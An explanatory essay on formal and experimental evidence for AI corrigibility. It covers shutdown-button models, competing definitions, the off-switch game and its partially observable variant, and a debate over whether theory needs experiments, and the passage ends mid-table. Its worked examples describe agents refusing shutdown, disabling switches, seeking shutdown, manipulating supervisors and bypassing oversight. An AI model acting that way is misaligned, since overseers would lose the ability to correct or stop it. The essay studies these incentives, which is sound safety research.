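# Evidence that an agent is aligned: proofs under stated assumptions and tests in closed environments

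## What has to be shown, and an example to follow

An artificial agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to achieve a goal. Examples include chess programs, warehouse robots, and the language models that now carry out long tasks on a computer. The people who build an agent want it to pursue certain ends, but what it pursues depends on its design and training and may differ from what they wanted. An agent is value-aligned if it pursues what its principal wants or values. The principal is the person or group whose wishes the agent should serve. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) is about how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions".

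Agent foundations is research that uses mathematics and philosophy to work out what agents are, what they will do, and what would make them safe. The name comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that published a technical agenda in December 2014. In a later update to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI gave the agenda a new title beginning with "Agent Foundations" to distinguish it from a second agenda it was starting. Alex Altair's *My research agenda in agent foundations* describes the hope as a mathematical account of what it means to be an agent, which would do for agents roughly what Newton's *Principia* did for moving bodies.

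In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue that extensive testing and a feeling that things will go on working are not enough for a system more capable than its designers. They recall an experiment in which a genetic algorithm, set to evolve an oscillator, produced a circuit that used tracks on the motherboard as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have turned up that solution, so the engineers could have learned little about the real board from good results in the simulation. Soares and Fallenstein ask for a precise statement of the problem the system should solve and a precise account of why this particular system should solve it. Only the account has to wait until the system exists. They compare the problem statement to Claude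 Shannon's 1950 description of ideal chess play as a search through the tree of possible moves. No machine can search the whole tree, but without the idea of the tree nobody could say what a practical chess program is approximating.

### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

Full value alignment is hard to state, let alone prove, because nobody knows how to write down everything a principal wants. Much of the formal work therefore concerns a weaker property, corrigibility. An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown and has no incentive to prevent either. Such an agent may have a thoroughly bad goal, as long as it lets people stop it and replace the goal. Value alignment does not guarantee corrigibility, since an agent that cared about exactly what its principal values might still resist a shutdown it judged to be a mistake.

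*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term to the field and set four requirements for a corrigible agent. It tolerates, and preferably helps, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage. It preserves their ability to correct it, even as it builds new agents or rewrites itself. Most goals give an agent a reason to resist correction, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates with the line "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent that someone has switched off or reprogrammed will usually achieve less of its original goal.

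An agent that is unsure of its goal and learns about it from people can still resist being turned off. Soares and colleagues give a deliberately crude example. Programmers tell an agent to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans, expecting to correct any alarming behaviour by expressing their dissatisfaction. The agent has plenty to learn, such as whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people better. But it would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people by turning it off, because the programmers' mistake is in the rule by which it learns.

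To get a version small enough for mathematics, they reduced correction to its bluntest form, a shutdown button. Their model has three steps: the agent acts, it observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and it acts again. The programmers have one utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) for normal work, which may contain errors, and another that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into a single function that meets five conditions:

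1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. Any agents that it builds obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it does its normal work.

Soares and colleagues never expected anyone to install such a button on a real machine. They point out that a simple program is easy to switch off, and that the difficulty begins only when an agent can consider disabling the button or persuading its programmers not to press it. None of the combinations they tried met all five conditions, and they called the problem wide open. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists an agent stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved design problem, although Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way to rewrite goals that is supposed to meet all five conditions.

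In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) divides the literature that has since grown around the problem into work that uses it to argue that AI threatens human survival and work that looks for technical solutions. Thorstad doubts that the existing arguments establish such a threat. Thorstad also gives a shorter formulation of the problem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in which the agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the button press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently.

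### States, actions, rewards and policies

Most of the theorems and many of the experiments use the same mathematical model, the Markov decision process (MDP). The easiest example to follow is a gridworld, a board of square cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from the AI company DeepMind, presents a set of gridworlds for safety research. One represents a warehouse where the agent has to reach a target through a narrow corridor, and people sometimes need to stop it there to avoid collisions.

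An MDP has four main parts. A *state* is a full description of the situation, which here means where the agent stands and whether the stopping mechanism is switched on. An *action* is something the agent can do, such as moving left. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state and depend only on the current state and action. A *reward* is a number the agent receives at each step. The agent chooses actions using a *policy*, a rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

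In symbols, S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of choosing a in s. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ that is at least 0 and below 1. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that follow from state s under policy π, the value of s is the expected discounted sum

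V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

The action-value Q(s, a) is the same sum for an agent that first takes action a and then follows π. In every state, an optimal policy chooses an action with the highest Q. Researchers call an agent with γ = 0 myopic because only the next reward counts toward its sum.

Often an agent cannot see the whole state. If the warehouse robot does not know whether the stopping mechanism is on, the right model is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent receives observations that depend on the state and has to form beliefs about what it cannot observe. Some theorems extend easily to POMDPs, because one can treat the agent's beliefs as part of the state. Hudson extends his main result in this way, provided that the agent can fully observe its own goal.

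Two refinements matter for safety. Leike and colleagues give each gridworld a second function, R*, which measures what the designers want and which the agent never sees. Where R and R* differ, an agent can earn a very high reward while doing badly on R*. Hudson makes the agent's goal, defined as the pair (R, γ), part of the state. In an ordinary MDP, the goal is outside the state, so nothing that happens in the environment can change it. In Hudson's version, the agent can foresee a change of goal, as it can any other event, and try to avoid it. Shutdown is the special case in which the new goal is to stop at once.

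### The running example

In the warehouse of Leike and colleagues, an agent that enters the corridor tile has a 50 percent chance of being stuck there for the rest of the episode. A button elsewhere on the board disables the mechanism, at the price of a longer walk. The agent has no means of ignoring the interruption. Hudson's version adds one: with every move, the agent also chooses whether to accept or refuse a shutdown request that arrives during that move. (His board also has a second shutdown tile, an unauthorised one, which the agent ought to disable. The example that follows leaves it out.)

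An agent heads for a target. On the way it must cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request, and it can detour to a button that disables these requests. The agent is meant to walk straight towards the target without pressing the button, and to shut down if it receives the request. It can fail by refusing the request, pressing the button, or trying to get shut down because that brings reward.

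A small calculation shows why we should expect the first two failures. In Hudson's settings, the reward at the target is 32, the discount factor is 0.95, a request comes 90 percent of the time, and an agent that has shut down gets nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent gets the reward at time 10 by the direct route and at time 16 by the detour.

| What the agent does | Chance of reaching the target | Value at the start |
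|---|---|---|
| Walks straight on and refuses any request | 100% | 32 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 19.2 |
| Makes the detour and presses the button | 100% | 32 × 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 14.1 |
| Walks straight on and accepts any request (intended) | 10% | 0.1 × 32 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 1.9 |

The intended behaviour ranks last. If the designers remove the option of refusing, pressing the button becomes the best policy, and it stays better than the intended one until the detour adds more than 44 steps. An agent that only counts rewards would rank the policies this way, even with no wish to survive.

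Rewarding the agent for accepting shutdown, the obvious repair, leads to the third failure. Suppose the tile lies two steps before the target. When a request arrives, refusing it is worth 32 × 0.95² ≈ 28.9 to the agent. A bonus of 2, one of the amounts Hudson tried, is far too small, so the agent still does best to refuse. A bonus of 128, which he also tried, is far too large. If no request comes on the first crossing, the best policy is to step back onto the tile repeatedly until one does. Soares and colleagues had proved a general version of this in 2015. They showed that some agents will accept a loss to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if the utility of shutdown is set too low, and to cause the press if it is set too high. A bonus equal to the value of refusing, about 28.9 here, would leave the agent indifferent, but that value changes if the target moves.

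Researchers disagree about whether seeking shutdown is always a failure. The worry in the 2015 paper is that an agent that wants to be shut down, but cannot press the button itself, may deliberately do something harmful so that people will press it. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, defends building agents that seek shutdown and argues that the design can overcome this worry. Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, arguing that an agent about to cause a catastrophe may do well to encourage such a request. In the warehouse, seeking shutdown is more clearly a failure, because an agent that paces back and forth on the tile delivers nothing.

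### Two forms of claim

Suppose someone announces an agent that behaves as intended in the warehouse. The evidence can be a theorem or an experiment. A theorem is about a mathematical model, and it shows that every system that meets assumptions A has property P, including systems nobody has built. An experiment shows that one trained system, usually a neural network with particular weights, had P on a finite set of runs.

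Hudson offers both a proof and an experiment. His main theorem covers every goal that does not include its own preservation as an end in itself, in any MDP of the kind described above. For his shutdown experiment, he trained networks from 64 random starting points for each method and tested them on four versions of a single board. The theorem is about agents that choose optimally, which a trained network only approximates, so the result does not automatically apply to the network. Even if all 64 independent runs succeeded, the failure rate on the same board under the same training could still be as high as about 4.6 percent, at 95 percent confidence, and the runs would give no figure for a different board.

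The pacing agent shows the gap in practice. In theory, a reward-maximising agent with a bonus of 128 keeps going back to the tile until it gets its request. Hudson's trained agents walked on to the target instead, because the calculation describes the best policy and training had not found it. Someone who had only the calculation would have mispredicted these networks, while someone who had only the runs might have concluded that large bonuses do not make agents seek shutdown, which would probably be wrong for an agent that optimises better.

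A true theorem can also mislead. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) gives an example from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that reading messages in his encryption system without the key was as hard as factoring a large number, and people called the system provably secure. The proof assumed that factoring is hard, which no one has proved. It also left out some of what an attacker can do. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that anyone who could trick the user into decrypting a chosen text would find the system much easier to break. Another scheme's published security proof contained an error. In the warehouse, if the model contains neither the crate nor the person who sends the requests, a proof that the agent never presses the button does not rule out the agent pushing the crate in front of that person. The proof would be correct,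 but the specification (the formal statement of the property) would have missed what the designers cared about.

### What the proofs are for

Some researchers want proofs that guarantee safety. *Provably safe systems* (2023) is a manifesto for that programme, written in the hope that interpretability research will turn what neural networks have learned into formal objects that people can reason about. Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, proposed combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs, as the basis for a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* objects that engineers' figures for physical systems are estimates, whereas advocates of guaranteed safety expect complex software at work in the physical world never to fail. An estimate that a DNA synthesis machine will produce a dangerous pathogen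 one percent of the time is worth much less than a guarantee that it never will.

Many people in agent foundations have a more modest aim. By 2013, MIRI's staff were avoiding the phrase "provably Friendly" because readers took it to promise certainty. They valued proofs as a complement to testing and for giving more confidence than one could otherwise have. Altair writes that he is not trying to produce provably safe AI and is "using proofs as a method for understanding the behavior of systems". He hopes such proofs will help answer, among other questions, how to tell whether a machine-learning system is, or contains, an agent.

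## Choosing the definition, and whether theory needs experiments

A proof that an agent has a property is only as relevant as its definition of that property, and researchers have not agreed on a definition of corrigibility. Soares and colleagues offered their five conditions in 2015 as a minimum, and wrote that they were not yet sure what corrigible behaviour entails. Later researchers have shortened, extended or replaced the list, so a robot in the warehouse can meet one definition and fail another.

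### Five definitions in one warehouse

The 2015 conditions are about incentives, meaning what a utility function gives an agent reason to do. If the designers fence off the disabling button and remove the option of refusing, the reward-maximising robot will shut down whenever a request comes. But Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a cleverer agent might find a way round the fence. They object to penalties for deception on similar grounds. A penalty gives the agent a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the penalty's wording doesn't cover.

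Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers an agent that can influence whether its shutdown button is pressed. The agent expects the button to be pressed with probability g if it leaves the button alone, a lower probability f if it tries to prevent the press, and a higher probability h if it tries to cause the press. Thornley calls an agent shutdown-averse if it reliably tries to prevent the press, and shutdown-seeking if it reliably tries to cause it. The paper's formulation of the shutdown problem rules out both kinds of agent. Thornley notes that this condition is narrower than corrigibility in the 2015 sense, which also requires the agent to repair the button and allow people to modify the agent itself.

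Thorstad's shutdown requirement applies only in stated circumstances, where the agent must shut down on request and must not try to prevent the request, whatever form it takes. For arguments about human survival, Thorstad picks the circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Nothing a warehouse robot does would lead to that, so a robot that refuses every request and presses the disabling button still meets this version of the definition, provided it delivers its crates competently.

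Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, bring the human into the definition. In their model the agent acts, the human decides whether to request shutdown, the agent decides whether to obey, and the system then shuts down or carries on, with some utility U for the human. They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience.** If the human requests shutdown, the agent shuts down with probability 1, along with any agents it has built. This has to hold even for requests that would never come up in practice.
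- **Vigilance.** The agent's conduct leaves the human vigilant. Given what they can see, the human requests shutdown whenever letting the agent carry on has a lower expected utility than stopping it.
- **Caution.** Shutting the agent down has an expected utility of at least zero, where zero is a neutral level. Without this condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

Under this definition, the same robot, running the same program, can be instructable by day but not at night if the day supervisor watches the corridor and the night supervisor falls asleep. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their definition describes a joint property of an agent and a particular human. The definition concerns behaviour and its consequences, whereas the 2015 conditions concern incentives. They see this as an advantage because one can test behaviour without looking inside the agent.

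Hudson defines corrigibility as a property of a goal. A goal is corrigible if the agent's optimal actions in every state stay the same when the transition probabilities are changed, from any set of states, so that updates sent through approved channels no longer alter the goal. The robot's ordinary goal fails this test when the robot cannot refuse, because the robot walks to the button only to stop a request from ending its pursuit of the target. If requests had no effect on the goal, it would go straight on.

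Some of the disagreements between these definitions are simple enough for a table.

| What the robot does | Meets | Fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices that the request transmitter is wearing out and tells nobody | Thornley | Soares and colleagues | Thornley does not require repairs or reports |
| Paces on the tile until an attentive supervisor stops it, which harms nobody | Carey and Everitt | Thornley | Vigilance allows more requests than necessary |
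| Shuts down on request, but jams the channel for new destinations | Thornley | Hudson | Hudson covers every change of goal |
| Obeys every request, but its work is holding up a shelf that would injure someone if it stopped | Thornley | Carey and Everitt | The robot is not cautious |
| Manipulates the supervisor into giving it a bigger battery, and does enough good to outweigh this | Carey and Everitt | Soares and colleagues | Instructability does not forbid all manipulation |

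Hudson's definition also has a gap, so proving that a goal meets it would not by itself rule out a robot that presses the button. The gap appears in an intermediate step of Hudson's own design, a myopic goal (γ = 0) that rewards each action with its action-value Q(s, a) under the original goal. This reward does not depend on what happens afterwards, so changing the transition probabilities cannot alter the optimal actions, and the goal meets the definition. Yet the optimal actions are the same as under the original goal. A robot that cannot refuse requests will still make the detour and press the button, because each step of the detour now earns the highest immediate reward. Hudson points out that the incentive remains and adds further steps to remove it.

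### A corrigible agent can still do harm

Even if a definition had no gaps, an agent that met it might do no good. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) presents a design with five ranked utility functions and proves that corrigibility and net benefit to the human are logically independent. The proof uses a one-round game in which an assistant has three options. It can act at once, which disables its off-switch; wait for the human to approve the action or switch it off; or switch itself off. The human gets utility u_a if the action goes ahead and u_o if the assistant is off.

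Let u_a = −2 and u_o = −1, and suppose the human approves everything. A corrigible assistant waits, tells the truth, receives approval and acts, and the human ends up with −2. Now let u_a be a small positive number and u_o = 0. An assistant that acts at once leaves the human better off, even though it has ignored the human and destroyed the off-switch.

In the warehouse, the harmful case could be a robot carrying a leaking drum. Delivering the drum does more damage than stopping in the corridor, but the supervisor signals the robot to continue. A proof that the robot is corrigible would still hold, but it would not show that the robot is value-aligned, since a robot that pursued what the supervisor valued would have switched itself off and kept the loss to −1. Value alignment does not imply corrigibility either, so a long record of useful deliveries is no evidence that anyone could stop the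 robot.

Nayebi restores the guarantee of benefit by also assuming vigilance and caution, using a result that Carey and Everitt had proved for every shutdown-instructable agent. Whatever the human sees before deciding, if carrying on is worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks for shutdown and an obedient agent complies. So whenever the agent carries on, doing so is at least as good as stopping. On average, then, the outcome is at least as good as always shutting down, which has a value of zero or more under the caution assumption.

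With Nayebi's numbers, the human gets 0 only if both assumptions hold, so the result needs both. If the human is vigilant but there is no caution, the assistant stops and the human gets −1. If we raise u_o to 0 but the human still approves everything, the human gets −2 again.

These assumptions are hard to meet, because both refer to the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt admit that anyone who had this function could build an agent to maximise it, and would have much less need to give instructions. They hope to get close enough to vigilance and caution without it, through methods such as AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan, or training that favours small and reversible effects. Whether such methods come close enough remains open, since Carey and Everitt's guarantee requires vigilance with probability one.

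One response is to drop obedience and ask only that the agent stop whenever stopping is better for the human. Carey and Everitt call this *shutdown alignment*. In their example of what it allows, a chatbot manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite of what the user says, so it stops exactly when it should. If the user's values then change and the user simply wants to be obeyed, the chatbot's conduct is worth −1 to the user, while shutting down would be worth 0.

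Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance are both needed to protect people against this, and that together they are enough. An agent with both does at least as well as shutdown through every change in the human's values and behaviour that preserves vigilance. This is a good argument for their definition because it derives the conditions from people's desire for an agent that still respects their wishes after they change their minds.

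### What the model leaves outside

Each definition also depends on a mathematical framework. In a standard MDP, the agent is separate from its environment, and nothing in the environment can alter it. A real warehouse robot is part of its environment. Its goal is stored in a computer that people can reprogram and a falling crate can damage. Its planner is far smaller than the world it has to predict, and it may be able to build another robot. Researchers in agent foundations call the study of such agents *embedded agency*.

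The choice of model limits which failures a proof can cover. Hudson notes that an earlier design by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong requires a state space that contains neither the agent nor the shutdown signals. Such a model cannot represent a robot that foresees its own shutdown and plans around it. Carey and Everitt treat the decision to obey and the shutdown as separate events, so in their model a robot that obeys after handing its work to a second, disobedient robot has not shut down.

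Hudson makes the agent's goal part of the state of the world, which complicates the mathematics. Reward functions take states as inputs, and states now contain reward functions, so Hudson has to restrict which reward functions are allowed. The best action now also depends on what the agent will do after an update gives it a different goal, so the optimal policies for all possible goals have to form an equilibrium.

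Hudson's model still partly separates the agent from the world. The result that corrigibility does not reduce performance assumes that an action has the same effect on the surroundings regardless of the agent's goal. Warehouse staff who knew which robots accept correction would probably treat those robots differently, which would break the assumption. Hudson expects the difference to favour the corrigible robots. The model also puts no limit on how much calculation the agent can do to find its optimal action, which is unrealistic for a planner running on a physical computer.

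A more basic doubt is whether an agent has a definite goal for the mathematics to describe. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They examine a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its decisions by assuming it optimises for that goal. The usual example is a mouse looking for cheese in a grid. Without the cheese, all paths are equally good, so random wandering looks the same as a perfect search. Even with cheese, the mouse may be after this piece, any piece, or an end to its hunger. Similarly, a robot that walks straight to its target could be trying to reach the target, reach it within a dozen steps, or get to the wall behind it.

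Looking inside the system does not obviously help. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that goals are undetectable, because networks can perform the same task with very different weights, and the classifiers were given only the raw weights. Their argument from the mouse examples is stronger. They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness describes how well a model fits a system, but accept that such measurements can still be useful if researchers are open about their modelling assumptions.

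This matters more for some definitions of corrigibility than for others. To apply Hudson's definition to a trained network, someone has to decide which reward function and discount factor the network has. Thornley needs only an agent that acts as if it had beliefs and preferences. Carey and Everitt need a utility function for the human, but they don't need to attribute any goal to the agent.

### Whether experiments can settle a definition

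In *Agent foundations*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, Alex Altair (2025) argues against settling such questions by experiment. Altair's work consists of reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems, and it has never seemed to need an experiment. Powerful agents do not exist yet, and building one to see what happens would be too dangerous. Altair also thinks that existing AI models do not display the phenomenon the field is trying to understand. Altair's main claim is that people have already seen plenty of agents, and that "we're lacking understanding of the information we already have". Chemistry did need experiments, because everyday observation could never have identified the true theory of matter.

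*Agent foundations* draws a comparison with computability theory, the mathematics of what machines can and cannot compute. Computation is the same whether it runs on gears or transistors. Once people had a good definition, they could prove important results without checking each one against a machine. Altair thinks that people in Charles Babbage's time, a century before electronic computers, could have worked out the theory if they had seen the need. Researchers developed much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer.

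An anonymous critic of the post argued that for every mathematical model that captures a complicated system, vastly more look similar and fail, and only experiments can tell them apart. The famous successes of elegant theory are a selected sample, because we forget the theories that didn't turn out to be useful. Computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea that formalises neatly. The critic also rejected the claim that there is nothing to experiment on, since humans and current AI models are both somewhat agentic, and the models are easy to test. If a theory of agents has no implications for either, the critic saw no reason to trust it about the first really powerful AI system, which may well be a mess of parts with no clear goal.

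The commenter aysja replied that much of science began with people thinking from first principles, and listed Einstein on simultaneity, Galileo on relative motion, information theory and Turing machines. Most experiments also end up forgotten, and a few great successes can justify a method that usually fails. The critic answered that these ideas succeeded because scientists then tested them and threw out the ones that failed. That is true of the physics, but it fits Turing machines less well, since no experiment was needed to show that Turing's theorems were correct. Experience did show that the theorems applied to the machines people later built.

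Altair wrote that Turing was trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Two commenters doubted this, and one recalled from a biography that Turing was working on a problem in pure mathematics. If so, the example shows that a definition can turn out to be useful for engineering even when nobody chose it for that purpose, but not that researchers looking for a useful definition can tell when they have found one.

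When challenged, Altair made a more modest claim. Altair had not meant "experiments" to cover all contact with reality, and worries constantly about whether assumptions match the world. After more than three years of work, there was still no theory that made strong claims, and so nothing to test. Altair eventually wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. That aim is hard to reconcile with the post's statement that current models do not display the relevant phenomenon, and it brings Altair much closer to the critics' position.

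Altair judges a definition by whether it captures what engineers want to build well enough for theorems about it to guide them. The critic wants falsifiable predictions about people or existing models, and an account of which parts of their thinking a theory of agents describes well and which it does not. Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared the field to string theory and asked for any testable predictions it had produced. Cole Wyeth offered one. Wyeth had predicted that language models, without extra training, would approximate reasonably well an ideal prediction method that favours simple programs. A test had supported this, but Wyeth called the link to theory very loose, and the prediction concerns learning rather than goals or shutdown.

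Both sides would therefore accept a successful prediction, but they disagree about how much confidence a definition deserves before it has produced one. The critic is right that mathematical elegance is poor evidence that a definition fits real agents, but wrong that researchers cannot find their mistakes without experiments. Nayebi showed with a few numbers that corrigibility does not guarantee benefit, and the gap in Hudson's definition can be found by reasoning alone. Other questions need observation, such as how often a warehouse supervisor is vigilant, or whether a trained robot behaves consistently enough for us to attribute a single goal to it.

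## Proofs that a specified agent has the property

Once researchers have chosen a definition, they can try to prove that an agent of a particular design meets it. One approach gives the robot the human's goal but keeps it unsure what that goal is, so it has a reason to leave the off-switch alone. Nayebi instead rewards the robot for waiting, heavily enough to outweigh everything else. Both proofs can be followed with small numbers, which also make their assumptions easy to see.

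### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a game with one human, one robot and one proposed action. The robot moves first. It can act at once, wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off, the same three options the assistant has in Nayebi's one-round game. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows U. The robot has only a probability distribution over U, and its goal is to maximize the human's utility.

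Acting at once is worth E[U], and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, waiting is at least as good as both alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The argument works for any distribution of U. It is an instance of the theorem that free information never lowers expected utility, because the human's decision reveals the sign of U.

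Suppose the warehouse robot is about to carry a crate through the corridor. It estimates a 60 percent chance that the supervisor wants the crate delivered, in which case delivery is worth +10, and a 40 percent chance that the crate holds recalled goods, in which case delivery is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the supervisor would stop a delivery of recalled goods.

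The reward-maximising robot that pressed the disabling button had a fixed goal, so a shutdown request could only reduce its reward. Here the request is evidence about the goal, and the result depends on this. If the supervisor pressed the switch at random, regardless of what the crate held, waiting would be worth only some fraction of 2, and the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that the 2015 model of Soares and colleagues in effect treats the button press as a random event, like a lightning strike, and that this is why the best it could achieve was an agent indifferent to its switch.

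### Mistakes, costs and other sources of information

Now let the supervisor make the wrong decision with probability e, whichever crate it is. A good delivery goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

At e = 0.4 this equals 2, so waiting no longer has an advantage. With these payoffs, a robot that assigns probability p, above one half, to the delivery being good should wait only if e is less than 1 − p, the chance that the robot would be wrong if it acted on its own. For example, a robot that is 99 percent sure should ignore a supervisor who errs 2 percent of the time.

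Sometimes that is what people would want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off-switch. But under the rule, the robot also has less reason to defer as it learns. They prove that a robot certain of U has no reason to leave the decision to anyone who might get it wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a version where the human sends the robot signals about their preferences. The robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, but otherwise it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

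The human in the original paper errs in a more realistic way, making more mistakes when less is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², waiting beats the next best option by

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's choices follow U, and for a given slope it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Everitt, Hutter and three colleagues, 2017) drops the bell-curve assumption and calculates the best action for any belief and any pattern of human error.

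Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain can make it less useful. They modelled a designer who builds a robot for unknown customers, each of whom can give a noisy indication of how much they value the action. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

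In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) examined three other assumptions: the players meet only once, the human is rational, and asking carries no penalty. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider family of games in which a robot serves a human whose goal it has to infer.) They found that minor changes to these assumptions can produce an agent that is not corrigible. In the warehouse, if each question holds up the line and causes a loss of more than 4, a robot does better to act without asking, even when its supervisor is perfect.

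*The Veto Variable* recounts Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own point that an agent with a second source of the same information may prefer to disable the switch, learn the answer, and only then decide. Suppose the robot can open the crate. Disabling the switch and looking inside is worth 6, compared with 5 for waiting for a supervisor who errs 10 percent of the time.

A wrong belief about the human can do the same damage. If the supervisor never errs but the robot believes the error rate is 45 percent, the robot values waiting at 1.5 and goes ahead. A coauthor's comment under *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* gives the example of an AI that is convinced someone loves vanilla ice cream. If the person asks for chocolate, the AI may conclude that they are embarrassed by their plain tastes. The same comment discusses "fully updated deference", the worry that an agent that has learned everything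 it can will have no reason left to defer. That might be acceptable if the agent has learned the right thing, but an agent with a misspecified model can become certain of something false.

How much this matters in practice depends on whether trained systems are uncertain about their goals. *The Veto Variable* conjectures that they usually have settled goals, in which case the theorem does not apply to them. It also acknowledges alignment researcher Paul Christiano's rival view that training which rewards deference and penalises resistance could make corrigibility stable without that uncertainty.

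### When the human knows less than the robot

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and keeps the others. The human is still perfectly rational, asking carries no penalty, and the AI shares the human's payoff exactly. Even so, the best policy can involve bypassing the off-switch.

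Their main example is about deleting files. A human's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. An AI assistant has some code that will delete the files. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

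| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human has to decide whether to run the code without knowing its type. The human refuses to run it on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where the average is +2. Each cell has probability one quarter, so the pair earns (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average.

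The assistant can do better for the human by waiting only when the code is modern and running legacy code immediately, which bypasses the human half the time. Legacy code then runs on both versions, with payoffs of 3 and −1, and modern code runs only on version 2.0, with a payoff of 5. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and Garber and colleagues report that no other pair of policies does as well.

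They also prove a general result that explains why the original theorem worked. If the AI's observations add no information to the human's, there is an optimal policy in which the AI always waits, and if the human's observations add no information to the AI's, there is one in which the AI never waits. The second case is a problem for applying the original theorem to very capable systems, which may have more sensors and think faster than the people supervising them.

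Giving the human more information can make the best AI assistant wait less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, a human who sees only the first digit gets the best result from an assistant that always waits, and the average payoff is 1. If the human sees the full version number, the best assistant runs one of the two types of code without asking, and the average payoff rises to 4/3, compared with 7/6 for always waiting. The human's better information makes possible a new division of labour with a higher payoff.

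Messages help if the assistant has enough different messages to choose from. In the original file example, a single truthful message about the type of code would let the human decide correctly every time, for an average payoff of 2. But Garber and colleagues construct games with a limited set of messages in which adding one more possible message turns an assistant that always waits into one that hardly ever does. They also show that if the human ignores what the assistant's waiting implies about the code, giving the human more information can lower the payoff, so the assistant may have a reason to keep them less informed.

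These assistants are all value-aligned by assumption, and the bypass helps the human in the file example. But an off-switch is there mainly in case the designers got the goal wrong. An assistant with a bad goal could also bypass it, so someone who sees only the bypass cannot tell whether the assistant has a bad goal or has a good goal and private information.

### Five rewards in order of priority

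Nayebi avoids the problem by not relying on the robot's uncertainty at all. The design adds messages to the game of Garber and colleagues, and its five utility functions, called heads, work as follows in a single round:

| Head | What it scores | Values |
|---|---|---|
| U₁, deference | Waiting, as opposed to acting or switching off unasked | +1 or −1 |
| U₂, switch access | Any change in the expected chance that the off-switch works | −1 to 0 |
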